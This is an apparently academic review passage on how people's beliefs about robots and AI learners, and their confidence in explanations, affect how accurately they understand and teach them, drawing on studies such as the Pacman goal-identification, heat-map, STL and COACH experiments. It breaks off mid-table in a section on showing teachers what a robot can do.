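In the experiment, 26 people worked with a physical Sawyer robot on a version of Sudoku that used colored blocks. The robot warned people when they were about to make the puzzle unsolvable. Some people heard only the warning, while others also heard which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of the 10 people who got only warnings failed the game, compared with two of the 10 who also got explanations. The other six people made no mistakes that called for a warning.

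The explanations do seem to have helped, but Tabrez and colleagues don't report how often the robot was right about what people knew. Participants had learned the rules and solved practice puzzles beforehand, so many of their bad moves may have come from not planning far enough ahead rather than from not knowing the rules. The explanations could have helped simply by making the warnings more convincing, since several people who got only warnings said they hadn't trusted the robot.

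Of the two people who failed despite the explanations, one was too absorbed in the game to take in the warning, and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor. The robot's model attributed every bad move to a mistaken belief about the rules, so it could not represent either reason. It also could represent a person missing part of the reward, but not imagining an extra part. It therefore could not have represented a mistake like that of Ana, who thinks the arm values something it ignores.

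The formula for Ana's choices allows for slips, because it gives her a 12% chance of leaving the laptop even if she thinks the arm ignores laptops. But it treats each slip as independent. If she is on the phone all afternoon, she may forget the laptop before every carry. After three such carries, the robot would be more than 99% sure that she thinks the arm avoids laptops, although she hadn't thought about the laptop.

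A different kind of choice can sometimes show which explanation is right. If Ana moves the laptop away from an open window when it rains, she probably cares whether it gets wet. If her choices don't settle the question, the robot can ask her what she expects the arm to do. Using her actions to decide when to ask would interrupt her less often than testing her after every lesson, and her answer would show whether the robot had interpreted those actions correctly.

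## Feeling that one understands and measurably understanding

A self-report is a person's own rating of their understanding or confidence. Self-reports are the quickest measure to collect because they require no test scenes or access to the arm's weights, but they often disagree with test scores in studies that collected both from the same people. Ana would probably rate her understanding of the arm highly, even though she is wrong about the laptop.

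### What self-reports ask

Most self-reports use a scale of five or seven points, for example from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Participants usually rate their confidence in an answer after giving it. Other ratings cover a whole session, such as how well participants understood the robot, how easy it was to work out its goal, or how satisfied they were with its explanations. These ratings may not agree. For example, a participant might find the robot easy to follow and still want more detail about its choices.

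Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined 30 items into one questionnaire. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". Negative statements, such as "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process", count in reverse, so a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high total. Totals range from 30 to 210.

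A total score means little without a comparison. In Silva and colleagues' own experiment, people who saw no explanations averaged 158, while people who saw the agent's probability for each possible answer averaged 145. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale has had no psychometric validation, which would check whether it measures what it is meant to.

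### Calculating calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions about which of two routes the arm will take, and say whether they are 90% or 60% sure of each answer.

| | Right when 90% sure | Right when 60% sure | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
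| Ana | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share correct. Ben's is almost zero, but only because two errors cancel out. He is right slightly less often than he expects when he is 90% sure, and more often than he expects when he is 60% sure. Calibration error avoids this by treating each level of confidence separately:

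calibration error = sum over levels of (share of answers at that level × |confidence − share correct at that level|)

For Ben, this is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.10.

Confidence can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. A person who is 70% sure every time and gets seven out of ten right has a calibration error of 0, but no one can tell from her confidence which three answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also check whether people are more confident when they are right. Ana fails this check too, because she is right half the time at both confidence levels.

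A scale that uses words allows only part of this analysis, since "confident" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. Researchers can still check whether accuracy rises with each step up the scale, or correlate ratings with scores. A correlation across one person's answers shows whether she was less confident in the answers she got wrong, while a correlation across people shows whether those who feel they understand more actually do.

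### Four Pacman agents and four kinds of explanation

Towers and colleagues collected both kinds of rating in their goal identification study. They trained four simulated agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for each dot it ate. The second earned a point for each power pill it ate and each blue ghost it caught. The third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for each time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

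The 100 participants came from Prolific and had taught none of the agents. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behavior, chose the agent's goal from the four, and rated their confidence. They answered four questions with each of four types of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a forecast, in text and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
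- a sentence naming the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the agent's next action

After each set of four questions, participants also rated how confident they were overall, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well they had understood. The table's two middle columns combine the published counts for "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Share of confident answers that were correct | Average understanding rating (1 to 5) |
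|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so only the videos helped much. But people felt confident about roughly half their answers even with the explanations that hardly helped. When they saw only the next action and marked an answer "very confident", they were right 20.8% of the time (10 of 48 answers), while guessing would average 12 correct answers. The difference is small enough to be luck, so these answers were about as accurate as guesses.

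Accuracy broadly rose with confidence only for the videos. It went from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 49% for neutral ones and 56% for "confident" ones, but reached only 60% even for "very confident" ones. The "very unconfident" answers broke the pattern, with four of the five right, but five answers are too few to matter.

The overall ratings would have misled anyone who used them to choose an explanation. Participants rated their understanding almost as highly with the next action as with the video, but they were right far less often with the next action. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last on all three overall ratings. Towers and colleagues think people may have found the forecast hard because it requires some idea of what a reward is.

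Participants' mistakes show that some of their correct answers were weak evidence of understanding. With the forecast, they identified the dying agent 50.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three. The dying agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus signs. With the videos, they identified the pill-and-ghost agent 69.3% of the time, but they also mistook the dot eater for it 46 times and identified the dot eater correctly only 41 times. They identified the dying agent correctly 45 times, but mistook it for the pill-and-ghost agent 28 times and for the survivor 21 times. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent.

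Towers and colleagues note several limitations of their study. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations had confused them. Four questions per explanation is not much data, and the survey had no attention checks once the questions began. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which could make those goals harder to recognize. These problems may have lowered accuracy, but they explain the overconfidence less well, since confused people should feel less sure.

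### Ratings that fall more slowly than accuracy

The four explanations in the Pacman study differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affected people's ratings. Baer and colleagues varied only how correct an explanation was. Their study concerns AI decisions in general and involved no robot, and the "AI" was a simple rule the researchers wrote.

The 200 participants, again from Prolific, saw a jagged curve and predicted whether the AI would label it A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and random ups and downs elsewhere made that stretch hard to spot. A heat map highlighted part of the curve, which overlapped the important stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it.

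Participants with fully correct heat maps predicted 69% of the labels correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%. Guessing would get 50%, so participants with the least correct heat maps did little better than guessing. Yet the share who agreed that they understood how the AI works fell only from 59% with fully correct heat maps to 40% and 37% in the two groups with the lowest overlap.

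Participants rated five statements about the explanations. Averaged across the groups, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24, although the ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83). Baer and colleagues warn that this average is partly misleading, because the correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct heat maps and mostly near zero in the other groups. The ratings were therefore most informative when the explanations were correct, but users usually have no way to check whether an explanation is correct.

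People's ratings of their own understanding can be accurate even when they don't match their prediction scores. Of the 23 people with fully correct heat maps who predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, 12 could describe the AI's rule, nine described a different rule, and two reported no pattern. Any of those last 11 who rated their understanding as low were arguably right.

### Checking rules that a robot must follow

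People can also be overconfident when they can see all the information. Engineers sometimes limit a robot's behavior with a formal specification, a set of exact rules such as "reach the flag within 30 steps and never enter a square next to an opponent". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such rules, and some robots learn them from examples. Researchers often say that people can easily interpret these specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this kind of claim, none of which had tested it on people other than the paper's own authors.

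Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses these languages. Each participant checked 30 specifications for simulated agents playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

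Participants' confidence was almost useless for finding their mistakes, since it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (d = 0.09). People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred rules written in English to formulas or decision trees, although no format led to significantly better answers.

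Participants usually recognized when the rules guaranteed a win but usually failed to notice when the rules allowed a loss, which is a dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), asked some participants to draw example paths before they answered, and for one group, software checked whether each path obeyed the rules. With only two possible answers this time, accuracy averaged 65% and didn't differ significantly between groups. People weren't reliably more confident when they were right in any group. Experience in science and engineering correlated with confidence, more strongly for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32). Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from drawing paths.

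Participants in both studies could read the rules in full, so they only had to work out the consequences. Ana also has to infer what the arm values, which gives her more ways to be wrong. But a specification can be much harder to think through than a reward with three features.

### Ratings that follow trust

Silva and colleagues used their questionnaire in an experiment with 286 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and, for most participants, explained its suggestion. Participants saw the agent only in pictures of a NAO robot, and the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions.

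People's questionnaire totals correlated at 0.56 with their trust in the agent and 0.43 with how socially competent they found it, but only 0.15 with the number of questions they got right. The last correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the two rankings share only about 2% of their variation (0.15 squared).

This is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence than it may appear, because the score counts correct answers about the stories, which people could often work out for themselves. A participant who understood exactly why the agent was wrong could score no higher than one who ignored it. To test whether the ratings reflected understanding, the researchers would have had to ask participants to predict the agent's next suggestion.

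### Why people feel that they understand

People overrate their knowledge of how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010), a later review, describes most people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps.

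One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Ana can start the arm, guide it through a carry and stop it. If a researcher asks whether she understands the arm, she may answer based on those skills.

The illusion doesn't fully explain the Pacman results, however. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain, whereas Towers and colleagues' participants were still overconfident when they rated themselves after trying to identify the goals. Perhaps people overlook gaps in their understanding when they answer multiple-choice questions, because they can always pick an option. If they have to write down how the arm chooses its route, they may notice that they can't explain it.

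A researcher could test this by asking Ana to rate her understanding before and after she explains the arm. A lower second rating would be ambiguous, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Ana might have become more modest in general without noticing any particular gap in her knowledge of the arm. A comparison group that explained a zipper instead would help separate the two effects.

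An explanation that is easy to take in may also give people the feeling that they have understood the thing explained. This would account for the high ratings of the next-action sentences in the Pacman study and for the popularity of the English rules in Siu and colleagues' experiment. It also fits Baer and colleagues' results, because their heat maps looked equally polished whether or not they highlighted the right place. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists moving pictures among the things that might make viewers overrate what they have learned. But the Pacman videos received the highest ratings and also led to the most correct answers, so an easy format isn't always misleading. An easy format doesn't always earn high ratings either. Silva and colleagues' participants gave their lowest ratings to the explanation that consisted of a few probabilities,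 which are quick to read.

Projection could also make people feel sure that they understand a robot. If Ana assumes that the arm wants what she wants, its behavior will seem to make sense without much thought. In the Pacman study, participants who saw only the next action chose survival for 36% of their answers, although it was correct for a quarter. That fits Towers and colleagues' suspicion that people prefer to believe in survival. But of the 400 answers, 86 were losing a life and only 59 were eating pills and ghosts, which was the least popular choice despite being a sensible way to play. Projection also can't be the whole explanation, because Baer and colleagues' participants had no reason to hope for A or B and still overrated their understanding. None of these studies tested teachers, who are probably the most likely to project.

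The evidence suggests that a lack of feedback is not the only reason people are overconfident. Silva and colleagues showed participants the correct answer and a running score after every question, and the ratings still had little to do with accuracy. Baer and colleagues gave feedback on all 20 practice predictions. Participants with the least correct heat maps got about half of these wrong, no better than guessing, and 37% of them still said they understood how the AI works. Feedback may need to show people why they were wrong, or continue for longer, before it changes how much they think they know.

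### How much of the gap is noise

Short tests may explain some of the disagreement between ratings and scores, because they produce unreliable scores, which weaken any correlation. Suppose someone can identify half of the Pacman agents' goals and knows it. On a four-question test, she has a 31% chance of getting at most one question right and looking overconfident, and the same chance of getting at least three right and looking underconfident. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes a similar point about the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities. Part of that effect is regression to the mean, although researchers disagree about how much.

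The published results of Baer and colleagues allow a rough check with Kuder–Richardson 21, a standard formula that estimates a test's reliability from its length and the average and spread of its scores. For the 20 test predictions, the formula gives the following values.

| Heat map overlap | Estimated reliability of accuracy scores | Highest correlation possible with a perfect rating |
|---|---|---|
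| 100% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.46 |

In the bottom two groups, nearly everyone was guessing, so their scores differed mostly by luck, and no rating could have predicted them well. The low correlations in those groups are therefore weak evidence against self-reports. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the low correlation in the 85% group, where some people clearly could predict the AI's labels but their ratings hardly reflected it. With about 50 people in each group, however, any one correlation could be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction.

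Noise also can't explain why people are overconfident on average. Participants gave 220 confident answers after seeing a Pacman agent's next action, and 28% of them were right. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so it should roughly cancel out over that many answers.

### What self-reports are good for

Ratings are a sensible way to measure what people like. If Ana finds a reward forecast tedious, she may stop reading it, even if it would have taught her a lot. This problem shows up in Towers and colleagues' ratings but not in their accuracy scores.

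Comments can also reveal difficulties that don't show up in test scores. In Hurley and colleagues' study, the two groups that drew paths were right almost equally often (66% and 67%). But eight people in the group that got no feedback on their paths said they were confused or frustrated, compared with one in the group that got feedback.

Researchers sometimes use ratings to judge whether people would be willing to use a system. The strong correlation between Silva and colleagues' questionnaire and trust gives some support to this practice. But participants who gave higher ratings did not accept the agent's suggestions more often, whether right or wrong. Stated trust may therefore be a poor guide to what people do, and observing their behavior, such as whether Ana lets the arm carry her coffee, would be safer.

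Confidence in a single answer is probably the most useful self-report for studying a teacher's beliefs. Two people may both predict that the arm will go around the laptop, one because she is 95% sure that it avoids laptops and the other because she guessed. A test that records only their predictions gives them the same score. But the first person holds a false belief that she is likely to act on, while the second may be ready to watch the arm carry something again to learn whether it avoids laptops.

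## How a wrong belief changes the corrections a teacher gives

The arm learns only from Ana's corrections, but her belief influences which corrections she gives. Not every mistaken belief changes a teacher's corrections. Ben slightly overestimates how much the laptop counts, but he would correct the same thing if he knew the truth.

### From belief to correction to update

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studies how a robot should respond when someone pushes it. The running example is an arm that carries a coffee mug while a person sits nearby. The arm treats a push as evidence that its objective is wrong and changes the objective's weights during the task. In user studies, a physical JACO2 arm started with a wrong objective, and participants managed to teach it by pushing. The model also assumes that people prefer to avoid the effort of pushing,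 so a person has a reason to push only if her mental model leads her to expect an improvement in the arm's behavior that outweighs the effort.

Suppose the arm starts with a probability of 0.2 that distance from the laptop matters to its teacher. After each correction, it applies Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(correction | distance matters) / P(correction | distance doesn't matter)

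Ana thinks the arm has already learned about the laptop, so she corrects only the tilt of the cup. That correction is equally likely whether or not distance from the laptop matters, so it doesn't change the odds that distance matters. Ben steers the arm away from the laptop. A teacher would do this with a probability of 0.8 if distance matters and 0.3 if it doesn't (the teacher might be making elbow room), so each of his corrections multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

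| | Arm's probability after Ana's corrections | Arm's probability after Ben's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| After 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Ben's column assumes that his corrections are independent. If he pushes three times during one carry to get around one obstacle, those pushes are closer to a single piece of evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that earlier methods also assumed independence. In their experiments, users conveyed their objectives best when the robot considered the whole sequence of corrections.

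Ana's column may overstate how well the arm learns from her. A learner could also treat the fact that she didn't steer away from the laptop as evidence. By the same numbers, a teacher fails to steer away with a probability of 0.2 if distance matters and 0.7 if it doesn't. One such omission would lower the arm's probability that distance matters from 0.20 to 0.07, even though Ana wants the arm to learn that it does.

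### Stopping early, overcorrecting and blaming the wrong feature

Ana's mistake is to think that the arm has learned something it hasn't, so she stops teaching too early. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, analyze this mathematically for a computer program that teaches a learner to sort examples into two classes. The program picks examples until it calculates that the learner's error has fallen below a target ε. If it misjudges what the learner believed beforehand, the final error is at most

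ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest proportions by which it underestimates and overestimates the probability of any hypothesis. With a target of 5% and misjudgments of up to 20% either way, the error can't exceed 7.5%.

If Ana thinks the arm gives a 95% probability to distance mattering when it actually gives 20%, the multiplier is 76 and the guarantee is useless. The program can also fail badly if it misjudges how fast the learner learns, since any such misjudgment leads to a final error of at least one half on some problems. Devidze and colleagues found that failures seemed to come mainly from stopping at the wrong point, and less from choosing unhelpful examples. They suggest checking the learner's actual progress during the lesson instead of relying on the teacher's estimate.

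A teacher can also think the arm hasn't learned something when it has, as Ben did when his belief lagged behind the laptop lessons. For the Bayesian learner above, extra corrections mostly waste time. A fourth would raise its probability from 0.83 to 0.93, and a fifth to 0.97.

Other learners can overshoot. Suppose the arm changes each weight by a quarter of the change in its feature's score. It already has the wanted weights, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and is taking the detour when Ben pushes it farther out. This raises its distance score from 0.9 to 1 and lowers its short-path score from 0.3 to 0.1, so the new weights are (0.5, 0.425, 0.05). Ben has barely changed the laptop weight but halved the weight on short paths, so the arm will now give up about twice as much short-path score for the same gain in distance score.

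Blaming the wrong feature can do more damage, and Ana's original mistake makes this error more likely. Suppose the arm has learned (0.5, 0, 0.1), so only the laptop weight is wrong, and Ana sees the arm pass close to the laptop. She is sure it has learned about laptops, so she decides it must give too much weight to short paths. She clears the table and pulls the arm from a direct route onto a longer one, which lowers its short-path score from 0.9 to 0.3. The short-path weight, which was right, falls from 0.1 to −0.05.

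The arm now takes the detour around the laptop because it has learned to score longer routes higher, giving the detour 0.435 and the straight line 0.405. It still gives no weight to the laptop, although Ana seems to have fixed the problem. If someone moves the laptop next to the detour, the arm will still take the detour, even though that route now passes the laptop.

Robots can already guard against some corrections that change the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues found that people who push an arm often change features they meant to leave alone, for example by tilting the cup while moving it sideways. They have the robot update only the feature that best matches the push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot learn less from a correction that none of its possible objectives explains well. These methods would help a teacher who changes a feature by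 accident, but they wouldn't help Ana, because she changed the path length on purpose and the arm has a feature that explains her correction perfectly.

### Teaching that depends on what the learner believes

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* works out how a robot should interpret a pedagogic teacher, who chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. In the paper's main example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have preferred to add spinach, so the robot concludes that she wants soup.

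In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, this approach produced the right meal 97% of the time when the simulated person usually chose well. The success rate was only 46% when she ignored what the robot would infer from her actions. With a much more erratic person, the advantage nearly disappeared, with success rates of 29% using this approach and 24% without it.

The simulated person either knows what the robot believes or infers it from the robot's behavior, and the model treats any mistakes in her estimate as random noise. Ana's mistake goes in the same direction every time, so more lessons wouldn't average it out. Someone in the kitchen who wants salad could mislead the robot in a similar way. If she thinks the robot is about to add the spinach itself, she may wait, and the robot will start on the soup.

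Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much a robot can gain from assuming that its teacher is pedagogic. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives the side-only shape a probability of 0.2. If the person places her block at the side, a literal robot, which assumes she is just building, raises this to at most 1/3:

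(2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 1/3

The 2 is there because a person building the taller shape has two equally good moves and would choose this one only half the time. Since 1/3 is still below one half, the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape, no matter how rational the person is.

When a person places her block at the side, a pragmatic robot, which assumes that she is teaching it, becomes certain that she wants the side-only shape. It reasons that if she wanted the taller shape, she would have placed the block on top, which would have left no doubt. But a person who wants the taller shape might casually place her block at the side without thinking about the robot's beliefs. The pragmatic robot would then build the wrong shape, while the literal one would have guessed correctly.

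Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this kind of mismatch is the more dangerous one: a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. They also tested simulated robots on demonstrations by 60 people from Mechanical Turk, who moved through grids where some tile colors lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on how well the learner did. Even with these participants' demonstrations, the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards no better than the literal one. Only 70% of these participants fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one.

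Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people's actions, which gives them more control over the result whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. This is a fair point when a person knows how the robot will interpret her moves, but someone who is wrong about the robot's beliefs has the same control and may steer it the wrong way. Their evidence comes from proofs and a simulated block task, so it can't show how often real users would do this.

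### Feedback that depends on what the learner does

Teachers who praise or scold a robot also rely on a mental model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had programmed the dog's behavior in advance. In the first two rounds, each group's dog cut through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the slow route.

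Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. They gave the same opening step in the third round an average of 9.8 if their dog had been crossing the green squares, −18.3 if it had been slow all along, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. So people were judging the step against what they thought the dog usually did. They had seen the dog's earlier behavior, so the study doesn't show what people do when they are wrong about that behavior.

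MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from s onward. The COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. A trainer would have to know the robot's policy to give the correct feedback, but in practice she estimates it by watching the robot.

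Suppose the arm takes the straight line 80% of the time, a middle route 10% and the detour 10%. The weights Ana wants give these routes values of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.84. The table shows her feedback if she knows these frequencies, if she believes the arm always takes the detour, and if she believes this and also attributes every straight line to a camera fault.

| Route | Accurate belief | Thinks it always takes the detour | Also excuses straight lines |
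|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Middle route | +0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Detour | +0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Because of her wrong belief, Ana scolds the arm for taking the middle route, even though that route is an improvement. Her feedback is 0.19 too low for every route, and in COACH, shifting the feedback on every action by the same amount doesn't change the average direction of learning. The arm therefore still learns to prefer the detour, though probably less steadily.

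Excusing the straight line does harm the arm's learning. The teacher now gives negative feedback only when the arm tries the middle route, so on average the arm learns to take the straight line more often. The harm comes from applying a wrong belief to some actions and not others, which people may well do when they explain away actions that don't fit what they believe.

One of the researchers also used COACH on a physical robot, teaching a small wheeled TurtleBot five behaviors in less than two minutes each. As an expert on the algorithm, the researcher probably had an unusually good idea of what the robot had learned. An older algorithm, TAMER, assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the robot's current policy. Under TAMER, the TurtleBot received a lot of praise for staying still, but drove off after a single weaker reward because the algorithm treated that reward as a lower rating of staying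 still. A trainer who praises a behavior less because she thinks the robot has learned it can therefore cause the robot to stop doing it.

Later work extended COACH but did not test trainers with mistaken beliefs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted it to learn from raw images in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original algorithm can perform poorly with three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges with all three. MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying how a trainer's model of the policy differs from the actual policy.

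### Interpreting feedback from a mistaken teacher

A robot that accounted for its teacher's false beliefs could interpret her feedback more accurately. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an experiment they describe, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their praise rewarded the wrong behavior. A learner that accounted for what the evaluators thought they had seen could have concluded that they valued grasping.

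In the theory, a trajectory's true value is a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of its features, and a person's feedback applies the same weights to the features she believes the trajectory has. Suppose Ana watches the straight line from a bad angle and thinks its distance score is 0.9 instead of 0.2. She rates it 0.90 instead of 0.62, higher than the detour's 0.84. If the arm is trained on her ratings as if she had seen the distance correctly, it will learn that passing the laptop is fine. Giving the arm the distance score she believed lets it attribute the high rating to her mistake.

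Even a perfect model of Ana's beliefs may leave her values ambiguous. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who rates four pieces of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. She never thinks she has seen a flaw, so her ratings are equally consistent with disliking flaws and with liking them. Adding a piece of code whose flaw she notices resolves the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other flaw. In general, an evaluator's values can be recovered if the features she perceives vary enough to separate the effect of each one. Ana would therefore have to notice, at least sometimes, that the arm is close to the laptop.

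This work is theoretical, and its proposal to approximate a person's beliefs with large AI models is untested. It also covers beliefs about what an AI did, whereas Ana may see the arm's path perfectly and still be wrong about its objective. Extending the idea to her case would help the suspicious learner from earlier. If the arm accounted for Ana's mistaken belief that it had already learned about the laptop, it wouldn't treat her failure to steer away as a sign of indifference, and its probability would stay at 0.20 instead of falling to 0.07. For the probability to rise, she would still have to say or do something about the laptop.

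### When an accurate belief should matter less

Some teachers demonstrate the whole task every time, whatever they think the robot knows. If Ana guides the arm around the laptop on every carry because that is how she would do it herself, the arm gets evidence about distance even though she is wrong about what it knows. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that a literal robot can learn well from such a teacher. Her belief could still affect the lesson indirectly. If she thinks the arm has already learned to keep away from the laptop, she may pay less attention to the distance while demonstrating, and Merker and colleagues' model predicts that the arm will then take her inconsistency as evidence that she doesn't care about it.

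A learner that chooses its own questions also depends less on the teacher's belief. The arm can ask Ana to compare a route near the laptop with one farther away, even if she would never have raised the subject. To answer, she only has to know what she wants. But if Ana decides when the questions end, her belief matters again, because she may stop before the arm asks about the laptop.

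## Experiments on teachers' understanding and the quality of their teaching

In theory, Ana's wrong belief makes her stop teaching too early or correct the wrong feature. To test this, researchers have to measure both the accuracy of a teacher's belief and the quality of the teaching. In several studies, researchers showed or told teachers what a robot had learned, then checked whether the robot learned more from their teaching. Most did not check whether the teachers' beliefs became more accurate, so it is hard to say why the teaching improved.

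### Scoring a lesson

One way to judge a lesson is by the reward the robot has learned by the end. Merker and colleagues use the learned reward to pick the best trajectories from a large test set, then compute the reward those trajectories earn under the correct weights. They scale the average by the range of rewards in the test set and call the result normalized reward. A rise of 0.02 means the robot's top choices improved by 2% of the difference in reward between the best and worst trajectories in the test set.

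Researchers can also count how many demonstrations or answers the teacher gave, and test the robot on cases she never showed it. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, combine these two outcomes:

efficacy = cases the robot can handle / all cases in the task

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

Suppose Ana gives three demonstrations, and her robot arm then carries the cup properly on 9 of 20 table layouts. Her efficacy is 0.45 and her efficiency is 0.15. Ben gives nine demonstrations and his robot arm succeeds on 18 layouts, so his efficacy is 0.90 and his efficiency is 0.10. Ana is the more efficient teacher, although her robot arm fails on most layouts. A teacher can therefore score higher on efficiency by stopping too early, as Ana's belief would lead her to do, so a study should publish both numbers.

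Sena and Howard link two common teaching failures to teachers' beliefs about the robot. A teacher who overestimates the robot leaves out cases it still can't handle, and one who underestimates it gives demonstrations that add almost nothing to the earlier ones. But a teacher may also leave cases out because she is tired, so observing these failures can't replace testing what she believes.

### Showing teachers what the robot can do

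Sena and Howard ran two experiments with physical robots and people who had no background in robotics or machine learning. In the first, 30 people guided a small arm through a tabletop maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. Each person taught the arm under three conditions. In one, they got no information about its progress. In another, after every demonstration, they saw a picture of the paths the arm would now take from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failures in red. In the third, they also got rules about where to demonstrate next, such as starting near a successful path in the area with the most failures.

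Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture (p = 0.006) and 14% with the picture and the rules (p = 0.017). The paper gives the improvement with the picture as about 180%, but 13.4 is 1.76 times 7.6, so the increase is about 76%. The procedure as described doesn't include varying the order of the conditions, so practice may explain part of the increase.

Sena and Howard also stopped counting a person's demonstrations once the arm could reach the goal from 90% of the starting points. Someone who didn't notice this and kept teaching got the same score as if they had stopped. The score therefore can't show whether the picture helped people decide when to stop.

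In the second experiment, 36 people from a horticultural production site taught a Sawyer arm to lift plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The four groups had nine people each, and every person taught the task three times.

| What teachers saw during the lesson | Mean efficiency |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 12.8% |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% |
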